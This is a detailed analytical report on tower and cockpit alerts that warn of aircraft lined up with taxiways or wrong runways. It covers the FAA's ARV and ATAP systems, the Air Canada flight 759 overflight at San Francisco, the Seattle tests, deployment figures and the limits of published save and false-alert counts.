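ARV uses aircraft tracks from STARS, which follows flights throughout the airspace around an airport, so it can alert controllers well before an aircraft nears the runway. In autumn 2023, it warned controllers at Lincoln, Nebraska, that a private jet about five miles out was heading for the wrong runway, according to RTX (2024), the parent company of Collins Aerospace, which develops the software. Collins wrote ARV on its own initiative after the San Francisco overflight, and the FAA accepted it in late 2019.

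ATAP projects a track until it meets a surface. ARV tests whether the track has settled inside a zone that engineers drew beforehand. The FAA's *National Runway Safety Plan 2024-2026*, which calls the function "Arrival Runway Verification", describes two types of zone. A Runway Normal Zone contains the path on which an aircraft approaching that runway should be stable. A Runway Alert Zone is one in which no arrival should settle, and the approach to a taxiway is an obvious case. ARV allows up to 512 zones. Once a track is stable inside one of them, the software applies these rules:

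- In a Runway Alert Zone, it sounds an alert.
- In a Runway Normal Zone, it checks the flight data to see whether the runway is open, and sounds an alert if it is not.
- In a Runway Normal Zone, it also checks whether this is the correct runway for that aircraft, and sounds an alert if it is not.

A taxiway alert needs only the zone and the track. The other two checks need up-to-date data on closures and runway assignments. A late runway change that nobody enters into the system could set off a nuisance alert, as happens with Garmin's "Check Runway".

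Under the FAA's rules, an alert requires the aircraft's track to be stable in a zone other than its own Runway Normal Zone, and that zone must be an alert zone or belong to a runway that is closed or not the aircraft's own. The stability requirement avoids alerts on aircraft that are still manoeuvring, but it also delays the alert on an aircraft that swings towards a taxiway late in the approach. *FAA Deploys New Surface Safety Tool and Updates National Plan* (2024), from the US airline pilots' union ALPA, describes the FAA's diagram as showing an alert when an aircraft strays out of its Runway Normal Zone, which is not enough to trigger one under the FAA's rules.

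The zones have to suit each airport. The STARS software already includes ARV, but the FAA's *Surface Safety Portfolio* explains that controllers cannot use it until the agency has adapted it to their airport's runways and procedures. At San Francisco, for example, the visual approach is angled, so a zone would have to begin after the final turn or bend to follow it. An airport with a straight ten-mile approach could have a much longer zone and an earlier alert.

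### The fourth capability and why some airports lack it

*Approach Runway Verification*, an FAA fact sheet for an airport with the system, lists alerts for closed runways, taxiways and the wrong airport, but not for the wrong runway at the right airport. RTX names all four cases, and the check for the correct runway in the FAA's safety plan is the rule that detects an approach to the wrong runway. The FAA's official glossary puts this case first. Its definition, which the flight-training company Angle of Attack reproduces in its own *Approach Runway Verification*, says that ARV alerts controllers to an aircraft that is on its final approach course but not aligned with its assigned runway.

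The FAA does not explain why some airports lack the wrong-runway check. Some may have little need for it because they have a single runway, which pilots can confuse only with the opposite end of the same pavement. Others may lack it because close parallel runways, frequent side-steps and late runway changes would cause nuisance alerts. RTX gives some support to the second explanation, saying that Collins is concentrating on airports with a high need and layouts that suit ARV, and that later improvements will allow wider use. If that is the reason, the airports without the check may include some where pilots are most likely to need it.

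The table compares the two tower systems, assuming that the track is good and that staff have entered any closure or runway assignment.

| Aircraft lined up with | ASDE-X or ASSC with ATAP | ARV with three capabilities | ARV with all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A taxiway | Sounds | Sounds | Sounds |
| A closed runway | Sounds | Sounds | Sounds |
| The wrong open runway | Silent, unless traffic there creates a conflict | Silent | Sounds |
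| A runway at the wrong airport | Silent | Sounds | Sounds |

### From the alarm to the go-around

The controller and the crew must both act on a tower alert before the aircraft changes course. The FAA's *Section 6. Airport Surface Detection Procedures* requires the controller to assess the situation immediately, by eye and on the display, when ASDE-X or ASSC sounds an alert. If the alert concerns an arrival to a taxiway, the controller must then tell the crew to go around. Honeywell's instruction to pilots, to go around "if appropriate", leaves more room for judgement. The controller still has to find a gap on the frequency and address the right flight. The crew must then recognise its call sign, accept an unexpected instruction and apply power.

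When the alert comes farther from the runway, the pilot may not need to go around. At Lincoln the controller told the pilot about the mistake and guided the jet to the correct runway. Chris Rogers of Collins says an alert a couple of miles out gives controllers and pilots a minute or more. From 2 nautical miles, that is correct for an aircraft at 120 knots or less, but an airliner at 140 knots would have slightly less time, 51 seconds.

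ARV alerts may reach the tower through approach controllers, who handle arrivals from a radar facility called a TRACON before handing the aircraft to the tower. If a tower has no working STARS display, the FAA's *Section 6. Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)* requires local rules for the TRACON to relay ARV alerts to it. The TRACON controller must then contact the tower before the tower controller can warn the pilot.

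The height an aircraft loses during each step can be estimated. Suppose, for illustration, that pilots apply power 5 seconds after a cockpit alert starts, 10 seconds after an alert that goes through a tower controller, and 20 seconds if the TRACON must also call the tower. An aircraft at 140 knots on a 3-degree path sinks about 12 ft a second, and flight 759 sank nearly 30 ft more after its crew advanced the throttles. The table gives the lowest height the aircraft would reach, assuming it is aiming for a point 1,000 ft past the threshold.

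| Where the alert sounds | Cockpit alert, 5 seconds | Tower alert, 10 seconds | TRACON relay, 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nautical miles from the threshold | 600 ft | 540 ft | 410 ft |
| 1 nautical mile | 280 ft | 220 ft | 90 ft |
| 3,000 ft | 120 ft | 60 ft | Lands before the crew applies power |

A cockpit alert always leaves more height than a tower alarm sounded at the same point on the approach, but in practice they sound at different points. Honeywell's taxiway alert and Garmin's "Check Runway" sound only when the aircraft is at or below 250 ft. On these assumptions, an aircraft alerted at 250 ft would descend to about 160 ft. A tower alarm would leave the same height if it sounded about 5,000 ft from the threshold, or about 7,300 ft if it had to be relayed. An ARV alert several miles out therefore leaves far more height than either cockpit alert, despite the longer chain from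 alert to pilot response, but a tower alarm 3,000 ft from the threshold leaves less.

The tower alert also fails if staff have switched it off. A facility's manager may temporarily inhibit ARV on some or all workstations when it interferes with operational priorities, but must report the decision and the reason to the regional director of air traffic operations. The FAA forbids turning off ARV's sound on any tower display unless ARV is inhibited.

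### Which airports have the alerts in late 2026

ATAP is installed at almost every airport that can run it. The FAA listed 12 airports with it in November 2020, including Atlanta, Dallas/Fort Worth and Chicago O'Hare, and completed installation at 43 airports in September 2022. The agency also says that all 35 airports with ASDE-X and all nine with ASSC have ATAP, a total of 44, but does not explain the difference. Expanding it further would require installing one of these two surveillance systems at more airports. Epstein (2023) reported in *New Radar Software Protects Against Taxiway Landings* that the FAA planned to test a comparable alert in Omaha for airports with neither.

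ARV has spread much faster because it needs no new equipment at a tower that already has STARS. When the FAA (2024) announced its launch that March, 13 airports had it. They ranged from Austin to small fields such as Elkhart Municipal in Indiana, and none was on the 2020 list of ATAP airports. RTX said at the time that the FAA planned to bring ARV to up to 84 airports. By 2 September 2026, more than 260 air traffic facilities had it, according to the FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Milestone in Air Traffic Control* (2026).

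The FAA designed STARS to support 432 of its towers and 145 TRACONs, according to *Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)*. If all 260 facilities with ARV were towers, about 60 percent of those 432 towers would have it. The real share could be lower, because "facilities" may include TRACONs. Adding the 260 facilities to the 43 ATAP airports could also count some towers twice, since a tower could have both.

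Some airports with neither alert have STARS in the tower but no ASDE-X or ASSC, and are still waiting for their ARV adaptation. At others, local governments or contractors run the tower, and it has no STARS display. Controllers there rely on their own eyes and on radio calls, according to the FAA's *Airborne Position Reference Tools (APRT)*. They may use a separate screen that shows aircraft positions, but the FAA does not allow it to connect to FAA networks or equipment. An ARV alert could reach these controllers only through the TRACON. Airports without a tower have no local controller to receive an alert.

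The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership of the US government and the airline industry, estimated in *Ground-Based Technologies* (2022) that equipping a tower that lacks STARS would cost about $1.045 million. About $728,000 was for electronics, displays and installation support. The rest covered engineering at the site, communications lines with two years of service, and overheads. CAST gave ARV as an example of what the installation would make possible.

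Two cheaper tools are also reaching towers, but they serve other purposes. The Surface Awareness Initiative shows controllers the ADS-B positions of aircraft and vehicles on the ground on a map of the airport. By September 2026, it was operating at 100 of the 220 towers due to receive it, and the FAA planned to add 44 more by the end of the year. It can show that airliners are waiting on a taxiway, but the FAA describes it as a display and does not say it predicts landings. The Runway Incursion Device, in use at more than 56 towers, alerts controllers when a runway is closed or occupied, which may stop them from clearing an aircraft to land on it.

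## What flight tests, simulator studies and a replay of Air Canada flight 759 showed

The FAA now has taxiway alerts in the towers of more than 40 airports, but in 2011 it refused a request to develop them. The request followed an incident at Atlanta on 19 October 2009, when a Delta Boeing 767 arriving from Rio de Janeiro with 182 passengers landed on taxiway M before dawn, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2011). Nobody was hurt. Controllers were handling the flight as a medical emergency. They had first cleared it to land on runway 27L, then changed the clearance to 27R, which they normally used for departures (Flight Safety Foundation, 2011).

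### The FAA's refusal in 2011

In March 2011 the NTSB asked the FAA to review whether ASDE-X could detect landings on taxiways (recommendation A-11-12), and to add an alert wherever the review found it feasible (A-11-13). The FAA turned down both in May, replying that accurate prediction of a taxiway arrival was "not possible without significant degradation in performance, timeliness, and accuracy" of the existing alerts for arrivals to closed or occupied runways. It considered those arrivals more likely than taxiway arrivals.

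The objection is that the angle between a runway and its taxiway is so narrow that the software's earlier predictions are less reliable. The FAA expected worse predictions for the runway beside the taxiway, more false alerts, and a missed alert when the runway was occupied and the software had wrongly placed the arrival on the taxiway.

The missed alert may be less serious than it seems, because the system still sets off an alarm when it wrongly places an arrival on the taxiway. A controller who responds by sending the aircraft around also removes the danger on the runway. But if the controller looks out, sees the aircraft correctly lined up with the runway and dismisses the alarm as false, no other alarm will draw attention to the traffic on the runway.

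In September 2011 the NTSB accepted that any review would have to weigh such trade-offs, but objected that the FAA had decided the outcome without doing the review. It closed both recommendations as "Unacceptable Action". The FAA's claim depended on how often the software would pick the wrong surface, and neither agency had a measurement of that.

Two more airliners lined up with taxiways at airports that had ASDE-X. In December 2015 an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 landed on a taxiway at Seattle-Tacoma in clear daylight. In November 2017 a Delta Boeing 737 at Atlanta lined up with a taxiway to the left of its runway. It descended to about 50 ft above the occupied taxiway before its crew went around, according to the NTSB.

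### The 2018 tests at Seattle

In February 2018 the FAA tested the alert at Seattle-Tacoma, though its *National Runway Safety Plan 2018-2020* dates the final testing to January. Engineers gave the taxiways the settings that ASDE-X already used to predict a landing on a closed runway. An FAA flight-check aircraft then flew several approaches in each of four taxiway-landing scenarios, one of which resembled flight 759. NTSB staff watched the flights and took part in the discussion of the results.

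According to the NTSB, the system predicted the taxiway landings and sounded an alarm when the aircraft was "within 20 seconds or 3,000 ft of landing". No false alarms occurred, even in the approaches involving taxiway B, which is beside runway 16L. The NTSB judged that the alarms left controllers enough time to respond, but did not report response times.

The NTSB's two limits, 3,000 ft and 20 seconds from the threshold, match only for an aircraft flying at about 89 knots, which is a light aircraft's speed. An airliner at 140 knots covers 3,000 ft in 13 seconds and about 4,700 ft in 20 seconds. If the crew applies power 10 seconds after a tower alarm, as assumed earlier, the aircraft would descend to about 150 ft after an alarm 20 seconds from the threshold, compared with about 60 ft after an alarm at 3,000 ft.

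Accounts of the alert in service don't settle which limit usually applies. In one case in the FAA's safety plan, an aircraft was lined up with taxiway E. The alarm sounded when it was between 2,000 ft and half a mile from landing, and the controller sent it around. That fits the shorter warning. According to a profile by the Service to America Medals, an award programme for US federal employees, the alarm sounds earlier, when the aircraft is 300 to 600 ft above the ground. On a 3-degree path, an airliner at 140 knots would be 24 to 48 seconds from touchdown at those heights. A warning of 24 seconds is close to the longer one in the Seattle tests, but none of the test results supports 48 seconds. The FAA's example is the better guide to how late an alarm can come because it describes a particular approach.

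### What the Seattle tests could not show

The NTSB concluded that the tests appeared to have resolved the FAA's concerns from 2011. The tests showed that the prediction is possible at an airport with a taxiway about 400 ft from a runway. But in its refusal, the FAA had cited trade-offs at some airports with close parallel runways and offset thresholds, and a test at one airport is weak evidence about the others. The FAA planned to evaluate each remaining ASDE-X airport and install the alert "where feasible".

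The absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If no false alarm occurs in n approaches, the highest false-alarm rate that still fits the result, at 95 percent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The NTSB says only that the aircraft flew "several" approaches for each scenario. If that meant five, the aircraft flew 20 in all, and a false-alarm rate as high as 14 percent would still be consistent with the results. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the FAA would have needed about 30,000 correct approaches without a false alarm. A test aircraft cannot fly that many, but ordinary traffic at a busy airport includes that many within months.

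Most false alarms would occur during correct landings by many different aircraft. A flight-check crew that knows the plan can hold a steady line to the taxiway, but ordinary traffic includes late turns and airliners that drift sideways in gusty wind. A single test aircraft also has only one set of equipment, so tests with it cannot show how the tracker performs with the mix of transponders and GPS receivers in normal traffic.

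The tests also did little to test the FAA's main claim, that taxiway prediction degrades the runway alerts. Engineers would have to compare how early and how accurately those alerts sound with and without the prediction, and the NTSB reports no such comparison. The FAA did go on to install the alert at Seattle in May 2018, which is some reassurance. In a report to Congress, the FAA (2021) listed ASDE-X and ASSC among three systems that can detect an aircraft lined up with the wrong surface.

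### Flight 759 and the tower system

Flight 759 is the best-documented case for judging both kinds of alert, because investigators had the flight recorder, radar data, radio recordings and a security video. The table covers the last 25 seconds, with distances measured from the seawall at the edge of the airfield. Most entries come from the NTSB's timeline, but the time of the replayed alert and the two lines marked "calculated" are estimates based on that timeline and the position of the runway threshold, about 650 ft beyond the seawall.

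| Time | Distance from the seawall | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:55:44 | 4,000 ft before | 300 ft | 20 seconds from the runway threshold (calculated) |
| 23:55:45 | 4,000 ft before | 300 ft | First officer asks whether the runway is clear |
| 23:55:51 | 2,600 ft before | 235 ft | "Caution Taxiway" sounds in Honeywell's replay |
| 23:55:52 | 2,300 ft before | 200 ft | Controller confirms the landing clearance, and the aircraft leaves the ASSC display |
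| 23:55:52 | 2,300 ft before | 200 ft | 3,000 ft from the runway threshold (calculated) |
| 23:55:59 | 500 ft before | 150 ft | Captain of the first waiting airliner asks on the radio where the aircraft is going |
| 23:56:03 | 450 ft past | 100 ft | Aircraft passes over the first airliner, whose captain says it is on the taxiway |
| 23:56:05 | 850 ft past | 89 ft | Crew advances the throttles |
| 23:56:07 | 1,250 ft past | 60 ft | Lowest point, over the second airliner |
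| 23:56:09 | 1,700 ft past | 130 ft | Controller tells the crew to go around |

San Francisco's ASSC gave no alarm because its rules did not then cover taxiway landings. The NTSB found that the system also worked as designed when the aircraft disappeared from the display for 12 seconds, because the aircraft had flown outside the area the display covered.

The controller noticed that the symbol had disappeared but was not worried, since he could see the aircraft through the tower window. The NTSB explains that the distance and viewing angle from the tower made it hard to tell an approach to the taxiway from an approach to the runway. When the crew asked about the lights on the runway, he checked the radar display, the ASSC display and the runway itself, and answered that there was "no one on runway two eight right but you". This was correct, but the crew had asked whether the runway was clear,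 so the answer did not reveal that they were over the wrong surface.

Whether the Seattle alarm would have helped depends on which of its two limits applied. A warning 20 seconds from the threshold would have reached the controller at about 23:55:44, just before the first officer's question, and the controller could have answered by telling the crew to go around. A warning at 3,000 ft would have been due in the same second the aircraft left the display. If the safety logic also lost the track then, the alarm might never have sounded. The FAA's later extension of the coverage at San Francisco therefore mattered as much as the new prediction software.

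### Honeywell's replay of the approach

After the overflight, the NTSB asked Honeywell whether its SmartLanding option would have alerted the crew. Engineers at the company's laboratory in Redmond, Washington, fed data from the flight recorder into a Mark V EGPWS, the model installed on Air Canada's A320s. The alert "Caution Taxiway, Caution Taxiway" sounded at a radio altitude of 235 ft, 2,600 ft before the seawall. On the actual flight, the crew advanced the throttles about 14 seconds later and roughly 3,450 ft farther on, after passing over the first airliner.

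The replay is good evidence that the alert's rules cover this approach, since real software processed the path of a real error. Several assumptions limit what else it can show:

- Honeywell had the alert turned on, at its default height of 250 ft.
- The recorder had not stored the aircraft's true track, true heading or vertical speed. Honeywell calculated them from the recorded magnetic heading, drift angle (the difference between where the nose points and where the aircraft goes) and pressure altitude, together with the local difference between magnetic and true north.
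- The aircraft had no GPS receiver, so the replay could not show whether reception that night was good enough for the alert to work.
- The replay contained no pilots. It showed when the computer would have spoken, and left open what the crew would have done.

The calculated track is probably the least serious of these limitations. Errors in it would matter most in a turn, and by 235 ft flight 759 had been flying straight towards the taxiway for more than 80 seconds. The absence of pilots from the replay matters much more, as the next table shows. The table assumes that the aircraft would have kept to its recorded descent until the crew applied power, then climbed as it did in the real go-around. The last row shows the actual flight.

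| Crew applies power | Height at that moment | Lowest height | Height over the first airliner | Height over the second airliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds after the alert | 170 ft | 140 ft | Over 300 ft | Over 300 ft |
| 10 seconds after the alert | 125 ft | 95 ft | 120 ft | 250 ft |
| 14 seconds after the alert, as flown | 89 ft | 60 ft | 100 ft | 60 ft |

If the crew had responded in 5 seconds, the A320 would have been climbing before it reached the seawall. If they had responded in 10 seconds, it would have crossed the first airliner only about 20 ft higher than it did, but it would have cleared the second, the Airbus A340 it nearly hit, by a wide margin. The NTSB used the security video to measure a gap of 13.5 ft between the A320's fuselage and the A340's tail, but because the image was small, it estimated the true gap at 10 to 20 ft.

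The cockpit alert and the Seattle alarm would have sounded within a few seconds of each other. The cockpit alert would have come 2,600 ft before the seawall, when the aircraft was 3,250 ft from the runway threshold, 250 ft before the shorter Seattle warning. An alarm 20 seconds from the threshold would have sounded about 7 seconds before the cockpit alert, but the controller would have needed some of that time to reach the crew.

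### Would the crew have responded in time?

The NTSB concluded that the alert could have helped the crew identify the error and go around at a safer altitude. It added that the crew would have been required to go around, because at that point the aircraft could no longer have landed within the touchdown zone. That requirement would have helped only if the pilots had accepted that the alert was right.

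The pilots might have hesitated for several reasons. The recorded alert would have sounded just as the controller was assuring them that the runway was clear, giving them opposite impressions. The captain had been awake for more than 19 hours, and it was almost 3 a.m. by both pilots' body clocks. They were looking for two runways because they had forgotten that 28L was closed, and the NTSB found that the taxiway's green centreline lights and other cues were not enough to overturn their belief that the taxiway was 28R.

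The crew of flight 759 were already uneasy. Before the aircraft descended through 600 ft, the captain had asked the first officer to check with the controller. The first officer later said that after the controller's reply he felt something was not right but could not make sense of what he was seeing. An alert that named the error would have told him what was wrong. Pilots who suspect a problem are likely to act on such an alert sooner than pilots who suspect nothing, so flight 759 may be an easier case for an alert than many others. The cockpit voice recorder might have shown how close the crew were to recognising the error, but the aircraft flew for about 40 more hours before Air Canada's senior officials understood what had happened, and those flights overwrote the recording.

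Radio warnings did not reach the crew of flight 759 reliably. The captain of the first waiting airliner spoke twice on the tower frequency, 6 seconds and 2 seconds before the crew advanced the throttles. His first message gave no call sign, and his second did not say which aircraft he meant. Neither Air Canada pilot remembered hearing a particular message between the controller's confirmation and his instruction to go around. A controller's instruction would be clearer, but it would use the same frequency at the busiest moment of the flight. The frequency was also congested. At least 38 seconds passed between the Air Canada captain's request to check with the tower and the first officer's call, and another pilot was talking when the first officer made it.

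The controller's response that night is a rough measure of how quickly a controller acts on a warning. He heard "where is that guy going?" at 23:55:59 and told flight 759 to go around 10 seconds later. He later said this first message had seemed out of context, and he gave the instruction about 6 seconds after the message that the aircraft was on the taxiway. An ATAP alarm would be less ambiguous than either remark, but he would still have had to look at the display, decide and speak. The crew acknowledged his instruction 2 seconds after he gave it, but they had already started to climb. Allowing 10 seconds between the alarm and the crew advancing the throttles therefore seems reasonable for an alert controller with a clear frequency, but optimistic for the frequency conditions that night.

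A relief pilot in the third waiting airliner blamed the slow response on having one controller do every job in the tower. The NTSB disagreed and attributed the controller's confusion to the situation. But it found that combining the positions had crowded the radio frequency, which would also delay the delivery of a tower alert.

### Simulator studies of pilots with runway alerts

To support its case for cockpit alerts, the NTSB cited a simulator experiment run by Honeywell, which makes them. *Flight simulator evaluation of pilot performance* (Khatwa, 2004) describes this experiment, the last in a series of evaluations that Honeywell used to refine RAAS during its development. Crews flew a Boeing 737-400 simulator through normal operations and abnormal situations associated with runway incursions, some with RAAS and a reference group without it. Each crew flew only one way, so no crew could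 recognise a scenario from an earlier run, but differences in skill between the groups could affect the comparison.

Khatwa measured the pilots' awareness of their position, their decisions, their workload, and how easily they learned and accepted the system. According to his summary, crews with RAAS were more aware of their position on the ground and on approach, recognised position-related conflicts earlier, and made better decisions, with no increase in workload. He observed no errors caused by RAAS, and the pilots rated the system very favourably. The summary gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so readers cannot tell whether crews recognised conflicts one second earlier or ten, a difference that could decide the outcome on a short final approach.

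Three features of the experiment limit what it shows about preventing taxiway landings. Honeywell was testing its own product. The scenarios centred on runway incursions, and pilots in an experiment expect something to go wrong far more often than pilots on a routine flight. Finally, RAAS lacked the taxiway landing alert, so the approach results concern only the routine call that names the runway. These results suggest that pilots listen to that call and use it, which is relevant to approaches to the wrong parallel runway, but they do not show how quickly a crew goes around after "Caution Taxiway".

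According to FlightGlobal, Honeywell used earlier simulator sessions with pilots to design the calls, testing ideas about which warnings to give and when. It also chose a female voice for RAAS, because the older ground-proximity warnings used a male voice and the laboratory thought the contrast would help pilots tell them apart. This addresses one risk of an unfamiliar alert, that the crew will spend the first seconds working out what kind of message they are hearing.

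After the overflight, Air Canada equipped its own simulators with an alert for aircraft not aligned with a runway. According to the NTSB, the airline had done this by 2018 to determine which settings would suit normal operations. Air Canada now uses the equipment on its aircraft and is one of 20 carriers with SmartRunway and SmartLanding, by Honeywell's count in The Star's *Airport runway close calls spur hopes for wider adoption* (2025).

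### Whether an alert should tell the crew what to do

How fast a crew responds may depend on whether the alert describes the problem, as "Caution Taxiway" does, or orders an action. Szasz discussed this choice in *Design of Experiment for the Pilot Evaluation* (2008), for a cockpit system that warns of runway collisions. The system's designers chose commands because they believed pilots under pressure cannot reliably work out the best action. But crews may prefer to decide for themselves, and may be the best judges of what to do in a runway conflict. The paper only describes a planned evaluation with pilots, so it gives no evidence that commands work better.

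Flight 759 supports the designers' view in one respect. Its two experienced pilots spent more than half a minute trying to explain what they saw, although the safe action was the same whatever the explanation. A taxiway approach is also simpler than a runway conflict, in which a crew may have to choose between stopping, swerving and climbing away. The only sensible option for an aircraft lined up with a taxiway at 235 ft over water is to climb away.

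The difficulty is with wrong alerts, such as "Caution Taxiway" on a correct approach to a runway missing from the database. Pilots who hear this description can check it against the painted runway number and the localizer, then land. They would normally have to obey a command to go around, so they would make a needless go-around each time the database was out of date. The FAA accepts needless go-arounds under its mandatory go-around rule for tower controllers. Honeywell leaves the decision to the pilots, which makes a wrong alert less disruptive but also makes the response to a correct one less certain.

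## What the operating record shows: saves, false alerts and misses

ATAP has run on ordinary traffic since May 2018, and the FAA has published a few totals. The best known is from March 2023, when 43 airports had the alert. Axios' *Airports get new tech to prevent off-runway landings* quotes the FAA's claim that ATAP had "helped prevent more than 50 wrong-surface taxiway landings" since its start at Seattle. There had been eight alerts so far that year. Epstein quotes Giovanni Dipierro, a former manager of the FAA's runway safety group, as saying that the aircraft controllers sent around after an alert ranged from a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, to a Boeing 757.

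Epstein's article left out the word "helped" and credited the system with preventing all of the landings. In its safety plan for 2024–2026, the FAA gives a higher total but makes a weaker claim, that ATAP detected more than 70 potential taxiway landings between 2018 and 2023. An approach that the software detected could still have ended on the taxiway, or the crew could have gone around before the controller spoke.

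The two totals may come from one running count. Epstein's article appeared on 10 March 2023, so that year's eight alerts had come in about ten weeks. At that pace, the count would have grown from 50 to 70 by about the end of August. The safety plan probably dates from around then, since it gives other statistics as of June 2023. If the totals do come from one count, the FAA described the same kind of event first as a landing that ATAP helped prevent and later as one that ATAP detected. Neither account explains how the agency decided whether the alert, the controller or the crew had ended each approach.

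ARV has no comparable total. The FAA reported that 77 airports had it in January 2025, up from 13 the previous March, but did not say how many alerts or saves it had produced. The best-documented ARV save involved the private jet at Lincoln in 2023, and that account comes from the parent company of the software's developer.

### Counting wrong-surface events

Axios also reports that the FAA counted 1,641 wrong-surface events between October 2016 and the end of 2022, 83 percent of them involving general aviation. The FAA tracks these events at every airport with a control tower, according to Business Aviation Insider's *Dipierro Helping Make Runway Operations Safer* (2022). The FAA's definition, quoted in SKYbrary's *Wrong-Surface Events* (2025), includes both attempted and completed landings and takeoffs on the wrong surface.

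Other totals cover different periods. The FAA's *Wrong Surface Hot Spots and Surface Hot Spot Standardization* (2020), a record of meetings on aeronautical charts, gives 1,285 arrivals from 2016 to 2020. *Avoiding Wrong Surface Incidents* (2022), a podcast page from the US business-aviation association NBAA, gives more than 1,300 events since 2017. The table shows each total as a yearly rate.

| Source | Period | Events | Events per year |
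|---|---|---|---|
| SKYbrary | October 2015 to September 2018 | 557 landings and approaches | 186 |
| AVweb | Two years to 2018 | 596 aircraft that landed or almost landed | 298 |
| FAA | 2016 to 2020 | 1,285 arrivals | About 260 |
| NBAA | 2017 to May 2022 | More than 1,300 | At least 240 |
| Axios | October 2016 to December 2022 | 1,641 | 263 |

The 1,641 events average almost exactly five a week, the same as the GAJSC's estimate. That estimate covers only approaches and landings, so the 1,641 probably does too. Including departures would give a much higher figure, since the FAA counted 851 wrong-surface departures from 2016 to 2020 alone.

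AVweb's yearly rate is 60 percent higher than SKYbrary's, although the two cover overlapping years. The FAA may have added late reports or changed what it counted. Its 2024–2026 plan includes validating wrong-surface events to improve accuracy. None of the totals separates landings from attempts. NBAA describes its 1,300 events as landings on the wrong surface, but the number is consistent with the counts that include approaches the crew broke off.

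These events are rare relative to traffic. Business Aviation Insider reports more than 44 million flight operations in fiscal 2021. If half of those were landings, 263 events a year would be about 12 per million landings. SKYbrary cites a review by the International Air Transport Association that found 164 airline reports of incorrect line-ups, or one in about 156,000 flights (roughly 6 per million). Airlines can report only errors that someone noticed, so the true rate may be higher.

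The general-aviation share has barely changed since 2022, when the FAA launched its arrival notices and AVweb's *New Airport Alerts Show Danger Hot Spots* also put it at 83 percent. The remaining 17 percent is about 280 events, or nearly one a week, and includes the airliners that carry most passengers.

### Why 50 out of 1,641 is not a success rate

ATAP could not have sounded on most of the 1,641 events, so the 3 percent found by dividing 50 by 1,641 is a misleadingly low measure of how well it prevents wrong-surface landings.

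The FAA began counting events 19 months before any airport had ATAP, and it installed the alert slowly. Only Seattle had it in May 2018. The FAA listed 12 airports in November 2020, Business Aviation Insider reported 41 in May 2022, and the last of the 43 got it that September. If the number grew steadily between those dates, the alert had been in service for about 90 airport-years by March 2023. The total would have been about 208 if all 43 airports had started in May 2018, so even these airports had the alert for less than half of that period on average. The 1,641 events also include those at several hundred other airports with towers, where general-aviation pilots do much of their flying.

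Even at an equipped airport, ATAP does not sound for an approach to the wrong open runway, so it covers only part of the total. The FAA's totals do not show how many of the 1,641 aircraft had lined up with a taxiway. The 3 percent figure is therefore possible even if ATAP caught every taxiway approach at its airports.

The FAA's definition also makes the total useless for measuring a trend. It includes any aircraft that lines up with a taxiway and goes around after an alert, because that aircraft tried to land on the wrong surface. The number of events would stay the same even if an alert stopped every such approach.

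National figures for runway incursions do not help either, partly because they do not count approaches to taxiways. Ryan (2026), in *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*, calculates that severe cases rose from nine to 13. That change could easily be due to chance. Ryan adds that the US Transportation Department's inspector general criticised the FAA for lacking an integrated approach to analysing its incursion data, and found that limited information on causes made broader analysis harder.

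The 50 saves are uncertain too, because some crews would have gone around without an alert. In six well-known cases between 2006 and 2018, an airliner or business jet lined up with a taxiway at a large US airport with no recorded alert. Three of them landed: a Continental Boeing 757 at Newark in 2006, the Delta 767 at Atlanta in 2009 and the Alaska 737 at Seattle in 2015. The other three went around: Air Canada flight 759, the Delta 737 at Atlanta in 2017 and a charter jet at Philadelphia in 2018. If half the crews on the FAA's list would also have gone around without an alert, ATAP prevented about 25 landings instead of 50.

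Six cases that made the news are a poor guide to that share, since a landing on a taxiway attracts more attention than an early go-around. A late go-around can be nearly as dangerous as a landing, as the Air Canada and Delta crews' low passes over occupied taxiways showed. An alert that made such a crew climb ten seconds earlier would be valuable even though the crew would have gone around without it.

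### What data would give a success rate

Two rates would show how well the alert works. One is the detection rate, the share of taxiway approaches on which the alert sounded, counting only airports and hours when it was on. The other is the share of taxiway landings that it prevented:

1 − (share of taxiway approaches that end in a landing with the alert) / (share that end in a landing without it).

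Suppose 30 of every 100 taxiway approaches ended in a landing before an airport had ATAP, and 3 of every 100 afterwards. The alert would have prevented 27 landings per 100 approaches, a 90 percent reduction. Counting every go-around that followed an alert as a prevented landing could give a total as high as 97. The FAA's published figure appears to be this kind of count.

To calculate both rates, and to see how much height the alert saved, the FAA would need the following for each taxiway approach:

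- the airport and date, and whether ATAP was working and switched on;
- whether the alert sounded, and the aircraft's distance and height at that moment;
- when the controller spoke to the crew, and when the aircraft started to climb;
- the lowest height, and whether anything was on the taxiway.

Working out how often the alert sounds needlessly would also require the number of alerts on correct approaches and the total number of arrivals.

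The FAA could get much of this from its own records. Since October 2021 it has used a tool called ARIA (Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment) to search airport surveillance data for possible collisions. Engineers could search stored tracks the same way for approaches to taxiways. They could also run ATAP's rules on tracks from before an airport had the alert, as Honeywell did with the recording of flight 759, but for thousands of flights. That would show how many alerts would have been false, and how many approaches that would have set off the alert ended in a landing anyway.

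The FAA already makes before-and-after comparisons for another programme. Its safety plan reports that runway incursions fell by an average of 78 percent at 93 places where airports had changed the layout, lighting, signs or markings. That figure may overstate the benefit, because the FAA picked places with unusually many incursions, and such counts tend to fall afterwards by chance. When a member of the charting group asked in 2020 whether the FAA's printed warnings about wrong surfaces made a difference, Dipierro replied that the agency had no way to know.

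ARV should by now be producing enough cases for a similar study. If the 263 events a year were spread evenly over the 500 or so airports the FAA wants to equip, the 260 facilities with ARV in September 2026 would see about 135 a year. The true number could be higher because Collins focused first on high-need airports, or lower because some of those facilities may be radar rooms and some lack the wrong-runway check.

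### False alerts

The FAA's totals don't include a count of false alerts from ATAP or ARV, but the eight ATAP alerts in early 2023 allow a rough upper limit on ATAP's false-alert rate. If the 43 airports averaged 500 landings a day each, they handled about 1.5 million landings in those ten weeks. If ATAP issued only those eight alerts, its false-alert rate was at most about 1 in 185,000 landings, even if all eight were false. A rate of 1 in 10,000 correct approaches would have produced about 150 false alerts.

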